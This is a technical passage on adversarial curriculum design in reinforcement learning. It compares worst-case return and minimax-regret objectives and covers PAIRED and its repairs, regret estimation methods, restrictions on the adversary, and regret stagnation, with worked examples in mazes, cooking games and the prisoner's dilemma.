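Dennis and colleagues also prove a property of minimax regret for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. If returns vary less among successes, and among failures, than the gap between the two groups, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret selects such a policy. In their example with two environments, one policy always fails and scores 0 in both, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Worst-case return favours the policy that always fails, because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret favours the other policy, because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the policy that always fails.

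The proof treats each policy's result in an environment as either a success or a failure, so it does not cover policies whose results are random. Another example has five environments and a safe policy that scores 75 in all of them. Each of five risky policies scores 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. The safe policy has the lowest worst-case regret of these six, at 25. But a learner that picks one of the risky policies at random has an expected score of 80 in every environment, so its expected regret is 20, even though it scores 0 in one game out of five on average. Expected regret can therefore be the wrong objective where a single failure is unacceptable, even if everyone can calculate it.

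### PAIRED: paying the adversary for a gap

A trainer who wants to use regret needs a number for the best achievable return. Dennis and colleagues get one by training a second agent. Their method is called PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the learner, and the antagonist is the second agent, which is on the adversary's side. One round of training on mazes goes as follows:

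1. The adversary builds a maze on a grid of 13 by 13 free cells. It places the learner's starting point, then the goal, then up to 50 pieces of wall.
2. The learner and the second agent each play the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the second agent's best return minus the learner's average return.
4. The adversary updates its policy to increase this difference. The learner and the second agent update theirs to score better in the maze.

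(Dennis and colleagues also tried training both players on the difference itself. Plain maze scores led to more complex behaviour, though the version behind their main transfer results used the difference.)

If the adversary walls off the goal, the learner and the second agent both score zero, and so does the adversary. To score above zero, it has to build a maze that the second agent can solve and the learner can't yet.

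The scoring also favours easy mazes among those the learner fails. A player that reaches the goal after $M$ of $T$ allowed steps earns $1 - 0.9M/T$. With a limit of 250 steps, the second agent earns 0.91 for a route of 25 steps and 0.46 for one of 150. If the learner fails both mazes, the adversary gets nearly twice as much for the short one. Once the learner can solve short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones, so a curriculum forms without anyone designing it.

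In theory, PAIRED's learner minimises worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium and the adversary and the second agent jointly play their best response to the learner. Without the joint best response, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the learner does at least as well as the second agent in every maze, which is a weak guarantee if the second agent performs poorly.

In the 2020 experiments, PAIRED was the only method under which the shortest route to the goal in the generated mazes kept getting longer, with unsolvable mazes counted as zero. In the hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED's learner succeeded in 40% of 50 trials, compared with 10% for the return-minimising adversary's learner and 0% for the learner trained on random mazes. It also solved the harder maze in 18% of trials, while neither of the others solved it at all. On the hopping robot, PAIRED's adversary kept the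 task feasible even at full strength.

The failure of random mazes in 2020 reflects the training set-up of the time as much as the method. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), Mead, Lacerda and colleagues trained a learner on random mazes alone, and it solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 51% of trials and a standard maze in 99%.

PAIRED can also fail to get started. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that filled the grid cell by cell, choosing among wall, goal, starting point and empty space. The longest routes its learners could solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual design. They suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind mostly produces impossible mazes. Neither learner scores on an impossible maze, so the difference between their scores is zero and the adversary gets no information about how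 to improve.

### Repairing PAIRED

Later attempts to use PAIRED often gave disappointing results. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* and found that the adversary often settled on a narrow range of mazes early in training. The adversary had to make dozens of placements before it received a single score, which depended on two players whose abilities kept changing.

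A different problem appeared in a car-racing game. The adversary found tracks that the second agent could drive and the learner couldn't, and the learner never caught up. Regret stayed high, so the adversary had no incentive to change its strategy, and the tracks became simpler over time. After five million steps of training, the learner still couldn't drive a simple round track, even though the second agent drove such tracks well using the same learning algorithm. Positive regret means that a better policy exists, but the learner may not be able to find it.

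Mediratta and colleagues tried two main fixes. One gave the adversary and both players a bonus for varied choices. The other, imitation, added a penalty when the learner acted differently from the second agent. The table gives the average success rate over 12 test mazes after training on mazes with at most 25 wall pieces.

| Training method | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
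| PAIRED with variety bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Replay of high-regret random mazes | 64% |

The last row shows prioritised level replay, which has no learned adversary. The repaired PAIRED roughly matched it here and beat it in car racing, where the best version had the two players imitate each other. In a second maze experiment, with up to 60 pieces of wall, the variety bonus worked best without imitation. So the idea behind PAIRED can work, but it needs tuning for each game, and the original results depended on more than the regret objective.

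### The cost of knowing the ceiling

Computing exact regret requires a best response for every scenario, which would mean a separate training run for each of the 43,758 scenarios in the nine-seat game. Villin and colleagues suggest approximating the best responses or using only a sample of the scenarios.

Estimated regret can be too high or too low, with different effects. Suppose the second agent in the kitchen knows only routine A. It earns 2 with the right-working partner, so the estimated ceiling is 2 instead of 8. The learner's estimated regret with this partner is $2 - (8 - 6x) = 6x - 6$, which is never positive. The adversary therefore keeps scheduling the left-working partner, and the learner ends up always playing A. All the estimates are now zero, while the true regret with the right-working partner is 6. Training doesn't correct this error, because the second agent practises with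 the same partners as the learner and has no incentive to learn B.

Overestimating the ceiling can make the adversary choose the blocker again. Suppose the estimated ceiling with the blocker is 4 instead of 0. Every policy then has an estimated regret of 4 with the blocker, more than the 3 that the adversary can force with the other partners. The adversary puts all its weight on the blocker, and the learner's updates vanish as they did under worst-case return. In this kitchen, an overestimate below 3 does no harm at the solution. The margin is smaller where the learner could eventually master every solvable scenario. In the example with one solvable and one impossible scenario, if the impossible one's ceiling is overestimated by only 0.05, the adversary switches to it once the learner succeeds more than 95% of the time in the solvable one.

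Luck alone can cause overestimates of regret. If every policy in a scenario scores 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, the true regret is zero. But if the second agent plays four games, its best score is 1 with probability 15/16, while the learner scores 0.5 on average. PAIRED's formula then gives an expected regret of about 0.44, so the adversary earns a steady reward for a scenario from which the learner can learn nothing.

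Dennis and colleagues tested other ways of estimating the highest achievable return. One compared the best performer in a population of agents with the population's average. Another trained two agents and used the return of whichever was currently better as the estimate. Both methods did better than training on random mazes and return-minimising training, but neither matched the original PAIRED. They suggest this was because the adversary no longer had a permanent ally to coordinate with.

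### Estimates from the learner's own games

Replay methods usually avoid training a second agent. They score a maze from the learner's own attempts, with the help of its value function $\hat V(s)$, a learned prediction of the return still to come from state $s$. Mead and colleagues describe the two most common scores. One, called MaxMC, uses the best return the learner has ever achieved in the maze, $R_{\max}$, as the ceiling:

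$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - \hat V(s_t)\big)$$

If the learner has never solved the maze, $R_{\max}$ is 0 and the score is usually close to 0, so a solvable maze can't be told apart from an impossible one. The formula also assumes that all the reward arrives at the end. In a cooking game that rewards each soup, a cook who has delivered five soups and has time for one more has a low predicted future return, so the formula would give a large gap even if the cook had played perfectly.

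Positive value loss has no explicit ceiling. It measures how far events turned out better than the learner predicted:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k\Big)$$

$\delta_k$ is the surprise at step $k$, meaning the reward received plus the new prediction minus the old one. The factors $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ give later surprises less weight. A learner that expected 0.2 and got 0.9 gives the maze a high score. A learner that expected 0.9 and got nothing has mostly negative surprises, which the formula replaces with zero. This is odd for a measure of regret, because unexpected failure is a better sign of missed opportunity than unexpected success. Mead and colleagues make the same criticism, though they note that the score has worked well in practice.

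Both scores tend to be low for impossible mazes, as a regret estimate should be. For the same reason, they tend to favour mazes that the learner already solves often and leave out difficult ones.

Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, starts from the best position the learner reached. Suppose a learner's expected return is 0.3 at the start of a maze. It wanders to a spot near the goal from which it would earn 0.8 on average, then wanders off again. If the maze has no random events, another policy could repeat the same moves to that spot and expect 0.8. The best achievable return is therefore at least 0.8, and the regret at the start is at least 0.5. With $r_k$ for the reward at step $k$ and $V$ for the true value of a state under the learner's policy, the general bound is

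$$R \ \ge\ \max_t\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big) - V(s_0)$$

The full method averages gaps of this kind over the whole game, looking different distances ahead.

The bound depends on true values, but the method has only the learner's predictions. If the learner predicted a value of 0.8 when standing beside a goal sealed behind a wall, an impossible maze would get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any maze the learner has never solved. This excludes impossible mazes, but it also excludes solvable mazes the learner has not yet solved, so the score again underestimates regret in those mazes.

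They compared the scores on ordinary mazes and on mazes with a locked door, where the learner may first have to fetch a key. These are the average success rates over eight test mazes of each kind:

| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes that need a key |
|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 76% | 52% |
| Replay with positive value loss | 75% | 3% |
| Replay with best return so far | 83% | 29% |
| Replay with maximised negative advantage | 92% | 84% |

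In the key mazes, replay with either of the older scores did worse than random training. Few random mazes require the key, and replay with these scores evidently failed to select them. Training on a poor regret estimate can therefore be worse than training without an adversary.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the new score did worse than replay with the best return so far. Most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible, because one unreachable box makes a puzzle unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that a preference for easier puzzles may help in that case. So no single estimate is a safe default, and the right choice seems to depend on how many of the scenarios are impossible, easy or hard.

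### Choosing teammates by regret

All of these estimates come from games with one learner and a changing environment. Erlebach and Cook (2024) applied the idea to teammates in a workshop paper, *RACCOON: Regret-based adaptive curricula for cooperation*. Their method samples the learner's training partners from a fixed pool according to regret. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) credit Erlebach and Cook with the cooperative version of regret and use it to generate new teammates. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists RACCOON among several recent methods that use a scoring function to choose partners from a population.

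In the two-room kitchen, for example, a program that sampled partners in proportion to the half-trained learner's regret would pair the learner with the skilled chef in 55% of games, the idle cook in 36%, the cook who blocks the doorway until near the end in 9%, and the permanent blocker in none.

A fixed pool of partners makes the ceiling easier to handle, because a trainer can compute a best response to each partner once and reuse it. But the learner only meets the kinds of partner that somebody thought to include. To add other kinds, the adversary has to create its own teammates. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes the difficulty as keeping these teammates realistic and cooperative while they still expose the learner's weaknesses. Regret alone doesn't ensure this, since a teammate can also raise the learner's regret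 by sabotaging the task for everyone except one chosen partner.

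## When can worst-case return be used safely?

Worst-case return can be used safely when the best achievable return is about the same in every scenario, because a low score then always means that the learner could do better. Training on it takes less computation than training on regret, which requires working out the best achievable return in each scenario. Villin and colleagues propose a weaker condition that excludes only degenerate scenarios. Under that condition, a single unrewarding partner can still dominate training. A trainer can also restrict the adversary, which limits the damage but gives up part of the worst-case guarantee.

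### A condition on the partners

The condition applies to the background population $\mathcal{B}$, the finite set of policies that fill the seats the learner doesn't occupy. The population is non-degenerate (Villin and colleagues write "non-degenerative") if, in every scenario $\sigma$ that a trainer can build from it, at least two policies get different returns, $U(\pi_1,\sigma) \neq U(\pi_2,\sigma)$.

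From this they prove that in every scenario of a non-degenerate population, some policy has positive regret. When two policies have different returns, the best achievable return is at least as high as the better policy's, so the worse policy has positive regret. They conclude that "no distribution can deadlock the policy learner into stale scenarios", and that an adversary rewarded for low returns can no longer succeed trivially.

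They consider the condition realistic for most cooperative tasks, and the rest of their paper assumes it. The condition holds if the trainer includes only partners who behave reasonably, or if teammates in the task can't completely cancel out what the learner does.

The condition is fairly easy to check. Finding two policies that score differently in a scenario is enough, so a trainer doesn't need a best response. But the check has to cover whole line-ups, because two cooks who each block one of two doorways are harmless separately but make a scenario degenerate together. In the nine-seat game with ten background policies, each policy appears in 19,448 of the 43,758 scenarios, so a single policy that always blocks could make 44% of all scenarios degenerate.

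The lemma supports less than the conclusion about deadlock. It guarantees that some policy has regret in each scenario, but the learner's current policy may have none. A learner that already plays a best response has nothing more to gain in that scenario, and an adversary that schedules only that scenario stops its progress. (A mixture can also be flat when none of its scenarios is, like the even split between partners who walk clockwise and anticlockwise.)

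### A partner who meets the condition

In the kitchen with routines A and B, replace the blocker with a partner who makes A worth 1 point and B worth nothing.

| Partner | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the left | 10 | 4 |
| Works on the right | 2 | 8 |
| New partner | 1 | 0 |

The two routines earn different returns with every partner, so the condition holds. A learner that plays A with probability $x$ earns $x$ points on average with the new partner, which is always less than the $4+6x$ or $8-6x$ it earns with the others. The adversary therefore puts all its weight on the new partner, as it did on the blocker. The learner then does best by always playing A, which earns 2 points with the right-working partner instead of the 8 it could have earned.

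This learner learns to play A more often because the new partner rewards it for doing so. Once it always plays A, its updates stop, because it is playing a best response to the only partner it meets. It still has 6 points of regret with the right-working partner. If A earned 0.01 points with the new partner instead of 1, the result would be the same, but learning would be a hundred times slower. The condition rules out scenarios with no signal, but not those with a low ceiling.

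A condition on the ceilings would. Suppose the best achievable return is the same number $u$ in every scenario. Then $U(\pi,\sigma) = u - R(\pi,\sigma)$, so maximising the worst-case return and minimising the worst-case regret are the same problem. Now let the best achievable returns differ by at most $D$, and let $R^*$ be the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can reach. The policy that reaches it earns at least the lowest ceiling minus $R^*$ in every scenario. The policy trained on worst-case return guarantees at least as much, so its regret can't exceed the highest ceiling minus that guarantee:

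$$\max_\sigma R(\pi_U,\sigma) \ \le\ R^* + D$$

Here $\pi_U$ is the policy with the highest worst-case return. With only the two cooperative partners, the ceilings are 10 and 8 and $R^*$ is 3, so the bound is 5, while the actual regret is 4. Adding the new partner, which has a ceiling of 1, raises $D$ to 9, the bound to 12, and the actual regret to 6.

A designer can sometimes make the highest achievable return equal across scenarios without training any best responses. If a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, a path-finding program can discard the mazes with no route, and the highest achievable return in every remaining maze is 1. Worst-case return is then a sound objective, though learning can still stall if the adversary keeps choosing solvable mazes in which the learner has never found the goal. In most cooperative games, the highest achievable return varies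 with the partner's skill and is unknown in advance.

### An unrestrained adversary in the prisoner's dilemma

The three-round prisoner's dilemma has a low-ceiling partner of this kind. The learner's nine training partners were:

- one who always cooperates and one who always defects;
- two who copy the learner's last move, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection;
- two who do the opposite of the learner's last move, again with different openings;
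- one who cooperates until the learner defects, and one who defects until the learner cooperates;
- one who plays at random.

The tenth scenario was self-play. Even the constant defector meets the condition, because returns against it vary. Villin and colleagues did not restrict the adversary's distribution.

The experiment compared worst-case return training and regret training with three other ways to choose partners: uniform sampling, self-play, and fictitious play, in which the learner practises with earlier versions of itself. Each policy was then tested with the 512 unfamiliar partners. Each table cell gives the average return, lowest return and largest regret.

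| Training method | Training partners | New partners |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 7.69 / 3.00 / 9.00 | 8.34 / 3.00 / 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 / 2.26 / 3.79 | 7.96 / 2.78 / 4.35 |
| Uniform sampling | 8.54 / 2.00 / 4.97 | 8.07 / 2.48 / 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 / 0.14 / 10.56 | 6.33 / 0.56 / 9.96 |
| Self-play | 7.25 / 0.47 / 10.19 | 6.49 / 0.86 / 9.65 |
| No training (random moves) | 7.40 / 1.50 / 5.50 | 7.47 / 2.18 / 5.20 |

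On the training partners, each of the first three methods scored best on the measure it optimises. Self-play and fictitious play did worse than random moves on all three measures, because they prepared the learner only for partners that behave like it.

The policy trained on worst-case return never learned to respond to a cooperator because the adversary focused on the constant defector. Only 7 of the game's 21 histories can occur against this partner: 1 in the first round, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, depending on the learner's own moves. While the adversary schedules only the constant defector, the learner's choices in the other 14 histories don't affect its return. The gradient for those choices is therefore zero, and they stay as they were when the adversary stopped scheduling cooperative partners.

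The largest regret, 9.00, has a different cause. A policy can earn 3 points from the constant defector only by defecting in all three rounds. It can't tell this partner from any other in the first round, so it has to defect against everyone at first and keep defecting for as long as its partner does. Two copies of such a policy therefore defect against each other in every round and earn 3 points each, while two cooperating copies would earn 12 each. Results in the paper's appendix confirm that self-play was this policy's worst scenario on both measures.

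Every policy that guarantees 3 points has a regret of 9 in self-play, which rules out Villin and colleagues' suggestion that another policy could match the worst-case return with lower regret. More practice with cooperative partners could improve the policy's responses to them, but it could lower its maximum regret only by accepting less than 3 points from the defector.

Defection also explains why the guarantee held with new partners. A player who defects earns at least 1 point a round whatever the other player does, so constant defection earns at least 3 points against anyone. Most cooperative tasks have no action that protects a player in this way.

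The figures for the other methods depend more on which partners are in the population. *A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, a 2024 workshop version of the paper, used only four training partners: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, one who copies the last move and one who cooperates until the learner defects. Worst-case return training gave a lowest return of 3.00 and a largest regret of 8.92, almost the same as with nine partners. Regret training reached a lower regret, 2.11, but its lowest return dropped to 0.92.

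The new partners in that version were 32 randomly generated policies that did not have to resemble the training partners. The regret-trained policy's maximum regret rose from 2.11 to 8.45 against them, and playing random moves had the lowest maximum regret, 4.5. In the later experiment, where every new partner was close to a training partner, the regret-trained policy's maximum regret rose only from 3.79 to 4.35. A regret guarantee therefore seems to extend to new partners only when they are similar to a training partner.

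### Trained partners in the kitchen

The cooking experiments are larger and closer to the intended use. Each cook sees only the part of the kitchen around it. Villin and colleagues used two layouts, Circuit and Cramped, and ten background partners. They trained the partners in small, separate groups so that each group would develop its own habits. Each partner's reward combined its own score with the team's total in a random proportion, and a second random factor set how heavily losses counted. They chose the ranges of these two values by trial and error to get diverse, cooperative partners.

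Each method then trained a learner for 40 million steps in three runs with different random seeds. Villin and colleagues tested the learners with ten new partners made in the same way and with the standard Melting Pot partners. Each cell again gives the average return, the lowest return and the largest regret, pooled over the two kitchens.

| Training method | Training partners | New partners | Melting Pot partners |
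|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 266.9 / 225.3 / 266.0 | 195.7 / 66.0 / 266.4 | 273.8 / 224.9 / 118.0 |
| Worst-case regret | 232.0 / 144.3 / 230.7 | 172.2 / 65.1 / 248.2 | 206.8 / 148.7 / 187.1 |
| Uniform sampling | 209.7 / 96.8 / 357.6 | 151.4 / 33.6 / 327.1 | 171.8 / 106.3 / 228.1 |
| Fictitious play | 129.9 / 0.2 / 483.5 | 152.2 / 16.7 / 369.7 | 121.5 / 40.7 / 294.8 |
| Self-play | 124.8 / 15.7 / 460.8 | 117.4 / 6.7 / 367.5 | 101.2 / 29.0 / 293.4 |

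With the Melting Pot partners, worst-case return training was clearly the best on every measure. Its average return was 67 points higher than that of regret training, about five times the standard error of the difference. With the other new partners, its lead was 23.5 points, which could easily be due to chance with only three runs, and the two methods had almost the same lowest return. That lowest return was far below the 225 points that worst-case return training guaranteed with the training partners, so the guarantee didn't extend to a second group of partners generated in the same way.

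According to Villin and colleagues, regret training may have done worse than return training because its best responses were too approximate. They trained each best response for 10 million steps, a quarter of the learner's own training, so the estimates of the highest achievable return may have been too low.

Their second explanation is that both adversarial methods may have beaten uniform sampling because a distribution that changes as the learner improves works like a curriculum, leading the learner to try behaviours it wouldn't discover under a fixed mixture. The average scores with the training partners support this. Uniform sampling maximises that average, so its policy, if fully trained, would have scored at least as high as any other. It scored 57 points less than the policy trained on worst-case return, so it hadn't reached its optimum. Much of the adversary's benefit in this experiment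 may therefore come from faster learning rather than from what the objectives reward.

No one has tested either explanation separately. Training the best responses for longer would test the first. To test the second, researchers could fix the adversary's final distribution and train a new learner on it from the start. If the curriculum matters, the new learner should do worse than the original.

These runs also provide little evidence about how well worst-case return training works with bad partners, for two reasons. First, the population contained no partner like the cook in the doorway. The policy trained on worst-case return earned at least 225 points in every training scenario, so no scenario had a ceiling below that. (The figure pools two kitchens, and the minimum in one of them could be lower.) Second, the adversary didn't choose every scenario. The program picked 5% of them at random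 to keep its estimates of every return up to date. With eleven scenarios, this guaranteed each one about 180,000 of the 40 million training steps.

### Restricting the adversary

A random share of games is one of several ways to restrain an adversary without measuring regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\max_\pi \min_{\beta\in\mathcal{C}} U(\pi,\beta)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of scenario distributions that the adversary may choose from (they use a different letter). The absurd solution in which every reward is zero arises when $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything. A smaller set can exclude it, but the learner's guarantee then covers only the distributions in the smaller set.

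**Minimum sampling rates.** Suppose the program draws a scenario uniformly at random with probability $\eta$ and otherwise follows the adversary. The learner's objective becomes a weighted average of its worst return and its mean return $\bar U$:

$$\max_\pi\ (1-\eta)\min_\sigma U(\pi,\sigma) + \eta\,\bar U(\pi)$$

In the earlier example with one solvable and one impossible scenario, setting $\eta$ to 0.05 keeps the weight on the solvable one at 0.025 or more. The learner's success probability then passes 0.9 after about 900 steps, compared with about 53 under an even split. A minimum rate therefore prevents a permanent stall, but most of the games are still wasted.

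The learner's worst-case return can fall by at most $\eta/(1-\eta)$ times the range of possible returns, which is about 5% of the range when $\eta$ is 0.05.

**Entropy bonuses.** The entropy of a distribution, $H(\beta) = -\sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\ln\beta(\sigma)$, is highest when every scenario is equally likely and zero when one scenario has all the weight. An adversary that earns a bonus of $\lambda H(\beta)$ has a reason to spread its choices. Its best distribution is

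$$\beta(\sigma) \propto e^{-U(\pi,\sigma)/\lambda}$$

so scenarios with low returns still come up most often, but every scenario keeps some weight.

The learner's best policy against such an adversary minimises $\sum_\sigma e^{-U(\pi,\sigma)/\lambda}$. A degenerate scenario adds the same constant to this sum for every policy, so it can't change which policy is best. In the kitchen with the permanent blocker, the learner's only optimal policy is to play A a third of the time, the same as without the blocker.

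But the blocker still takes up training time. When the learner plays each routine half the time, the cooperative partners appear in 38% of games if $\lambda = 5$ and in fewer than 1% if $\lambda = 1$. A larger bonus speeds up learning, but it also weakens the guarantee, because with $n$ scenarios the learner's worst-case return can be up to $\lambda \ln n$ below the best possible.

*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) provides evidence on both restrictions. Its method uses a teacher network that picks tasks for a student and earns the negative of the student's return. The paper's appendix reports that training sometimes collapsed because of the teacher's choice of tasks. The remedies were an entropy bonus and a warm-up period in which the student practised every task before the teacher took over. The method also sets a minimum probability for each task so that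 the student doesn't forget tasks it has mastered.

An experiment on six grid-world tasks removed these parts one at a time, with ten runs for each version. Without the entropy bonus, the student's success rate dropped from 0.20 to 0.11 on the hard tasks and from 0.46 to 0.38 on the middle ones. Without the minimum probabilities, many runs failed to converge on the easy and middle tasks. The warm-up made almost no difference to the final scores.

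The minimum probabilities matter more here than the theory suggests. If the student forgets a task in an exact game, its return on that task falls and the adversary brings the task back. According to the paper, such corrections often make training oscillate in practice.

The experiment doesn't show whether these restrictions are enough when some tasks are impossible. Human players had some success at every level of difficulty, so the tasks were probably all solvable. The student also had no teammates. According to the appendix, the teacher gets a reward of zero when the student earns nothing. This can't discourage impossible tasks, because the teacher's other possible rewards are zero or negative.

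A trainer who has some idea of which partners are likely can build a reference distribution from it, then keep the adversary within a fixed distance of that reference by letting it change only part of the distribution. The set of permitted distributions is often called an ambiguity set. Villin and colleagues mention this option in a footnote and credit it to earlier work by Li, Dong and Han, but they let their own adversary choose any distribution.

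Suppose the reference distribution gives the three partners in the kitchen equal probability, and the adversary may reassign up to a fifth of the games. It moves them from the partner with whom the learner scores best to the one with whom it scores worst. The learner then loses least by equalizing its returns with the two cooperative partners, which again means playing A a third of the time.

With the new partner who makes A worth 1 point and B worth nothing, the three restrictions lead to different policies:

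| Restriction | Probability of A | Return, left | Return, right | Return, new partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 5% of games at random | 1.00 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| Entropy bonus, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.89 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 0.89 | 5.3 |
| Entropy bonus, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.54 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 0.54 | 3.2 |
| At most a fifth of games reassigned | 0.33 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.33 | 4.0 |

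The random games change nothing, because uniform sampling also favours A in this kitchen, by 13 points to 12 over the three partners. A minimum sampling rate gives the learner a signal from every scenario, but it hardly changes what the objective rewards.

The larger entropy bonus brings the regret close to 3, the lowest possible here, without any estimate of the best achievable returns. It works because $\lambda = 5$ is comparable to the differences between the returns, but a trainer wouldn't usually know those differences beforehand. The formal guarantee is also uninformative at this setting. It allows a loss of 5.5 points from a worst-case return that could never exceed 1, although the actual loss is 0.46.

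Limiting the distance from the even split guarantees the learner a minimum average return over every mixture within that distance. It gives no useful guarantee with any single partner, though, and protection against a single unknown partner was the original reason for worst-case training. The trainer also has to choose a reference distribution, which is the kind of assumption about future partners that worst-case training was supposed to avoid.

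**Bounded changes to a partner's behaviour.** The restrictions so far limit how often each scenario comes up. A trainer can also limit how far the adversary may alter the partners themselves. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, for example, the adversary can use only partners that a frozen generative model is able to produce. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, put a price on each departure from the real partner's behaviour. If $y$ gives the probabilities of the partner's actions, the learner's adjusted return is

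$$U^\tau(\pi,y) = \min_p\Big[\,U(\pi,p) + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,y)\Big]$$

An imaginary adversary replaces the partner's action probabilities $y$ with other probabilities $p$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p,y) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{y(a)}$ measures how far $p$ is from $y$, and $\tau$ controls the penalty for moving away. The divergence is infinite if $p$ gives any probability to an action that the partner never takes, so the adversary can't turn a cook who never stands in the doorway into one who blocks it.

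It can still exaggerate a partner's bad habit. Suppose a partner helps with probability 0.9, giving a return of 10, and blocks with probability 0.1, giving a return of 0. At $\tau = 0.1$, the adversary raises the probability of blocking to 0.23. At $\tau = 1$, it raises it to 0.9996, and the learner effectively faces the permanent blocker again. The same $\tau$ can therefore be mild in a game with small rewards and close to a full worst case in one with large rewards.

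The formula also guarantees that if the real partner behaves according to $p$ instead of $y$, the learner's expected return is at least $U^\tau(\pi,y) - \mathrm{KL}(p,y)/\tau$. This guarantee weakens as $p$ diverges from $y$, so it protects the learner from partners who act somewhat differently from those it trained with, but gives little or no protection from completely different ones.

Qu and colleagues apply this to games in which all players share the reward but each is penalized for its own effort. Without the adversary, a learner can learn to let its partner do most of the work, which fails when a new partner does less. When an adversary can reduce the partner's effort during training, relying on the partner lowers the learner's return. In their experiments, agents trained this way worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with a standard algorithm.

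The adversary can still be too strong. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalized for the force it uses. At the ordinary equilibrium, each supplies a third of the force needed, so the object falls short. As $\tau$ rises, both robots push harder. Each robot's total score improves at first, then declines as the penalty for the extra force outweighs the benefit. In some of the other games tested, this caution lowered performance.

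## Can training on the worst-case regret stall too?

Training on worst-case regret can also stall, even when every regret value is exact. Regret measures the learner against a policy made for one scenario. If two scenarios require opposite behaviour and the learner can't tell them apart in time, no single policy can remove the regret in both. The adversary may then keep choosing these two scenarios after the learner has done all it can in them, and neglect others where the learner could still improve.

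### Two objects and two teammates

Wang and colleagues give a one-step example of such irreducible regret. Two agents each pick up one of two objects at the same time, and they succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. Success is worth 1 point and failure 0.

A learner that takes the first object with probability $q$ has regret $q$ with the first teammate and $1-q$ with the second. As with the partners in the ring-shaped corridor, tossing a fair coin is best, and no policy can get the larger of the two regrets below one half. If the adversary gives the first teammate weight $b$, the learner's expected regret is

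$$b\,q + (1-b)(1-q)$$

At $b = 1/2$, the even mixture, this equals one half for every $q$, so the learner's gradient is zero. Neither scenario is degenerate, however, because returns with either teammate alone range from 0 to 1.

A flat mixture of this kind doesn't trap the learner in the way that a permanent blocker does. If the learner takes the first object more than half the time, its regret with the first teammate is higher, so the adversary schedules that teammate more often. The mixture is then no longer flat, and the learner moves back. With the same update rules and step sizes as in the example with one solvable and one impossible scenario, a learner that starts at $q = 0.6$ goes through this cycle:

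| Step | Probability of taking the first object $q$ | Weight on the first teammate $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Training circles the solution instead of freezing. Over a cycle, $q$ averages 0.50, which is the best policy. But the swings get wider, so a trainer who keeps only the last policy may get one that clearly favours one object. Smaller steps slow this widening.

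A longer game makes the problem much smaller. If the learner plays ten rounds with the same teammate, it can guess in the first round, see what the teammate took, and take the other object from then on. It expects 9.5 points out of 10, so the total regret is still one half, but that is only 5% of the best achievable return. This is why Wang and colleagues let the learner's choices depend on everything it has seen so far. However, the approach works only if the first mistake does little harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who cooperates until the learner defects will punish a single exploratory defection for the rest of the game.

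### What the adversary leaves out

If the two teammates were the only scenarios, irreducible regret would do no harm, because a learner at $q = 1/2$ already has the best policy available. We can add a third teammate who wears a red hat, so the learner recognises it before acting. With this teammate, the learner has to press one of two buttons. The right one earns 0.4 points and the wrong one earns nothing.

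The learner's regret with the red-hatted teammate is at most 0.4, and the adversary can always get a regret of 0.5 from the other two. At the solution, the adversary therefore never schedules the red-hatted teammate. Every policy with $q = 1/2$ has the lowest possible worst-case regret, whichever button it presses with that teammate.

Suppose the learner starts at $q = 1/2$ and presses the right button 10% of the time, while the adversary starts with equal weights. With the same step sizes as before, the red-hatted teammate's weight reaches zero at the eighth step. By then the learner's chance of pressing the right button has risen only from 0.100 to 0.105, and it stays there. The learner could have learned the button without doing any worse with the other two teammates.

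Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) described this failure in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* and called it regret stagnation. In their example, some mazes are T-shaped, with the goal at the end of one arm, and the learner can't see which. It earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1. In ordinary mazes the reward for reaching the goal is 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9. The adversary settles on showing only T-mazes, with the goal in each arm half the time, and the learner may never learn to solve an ordinary maze.

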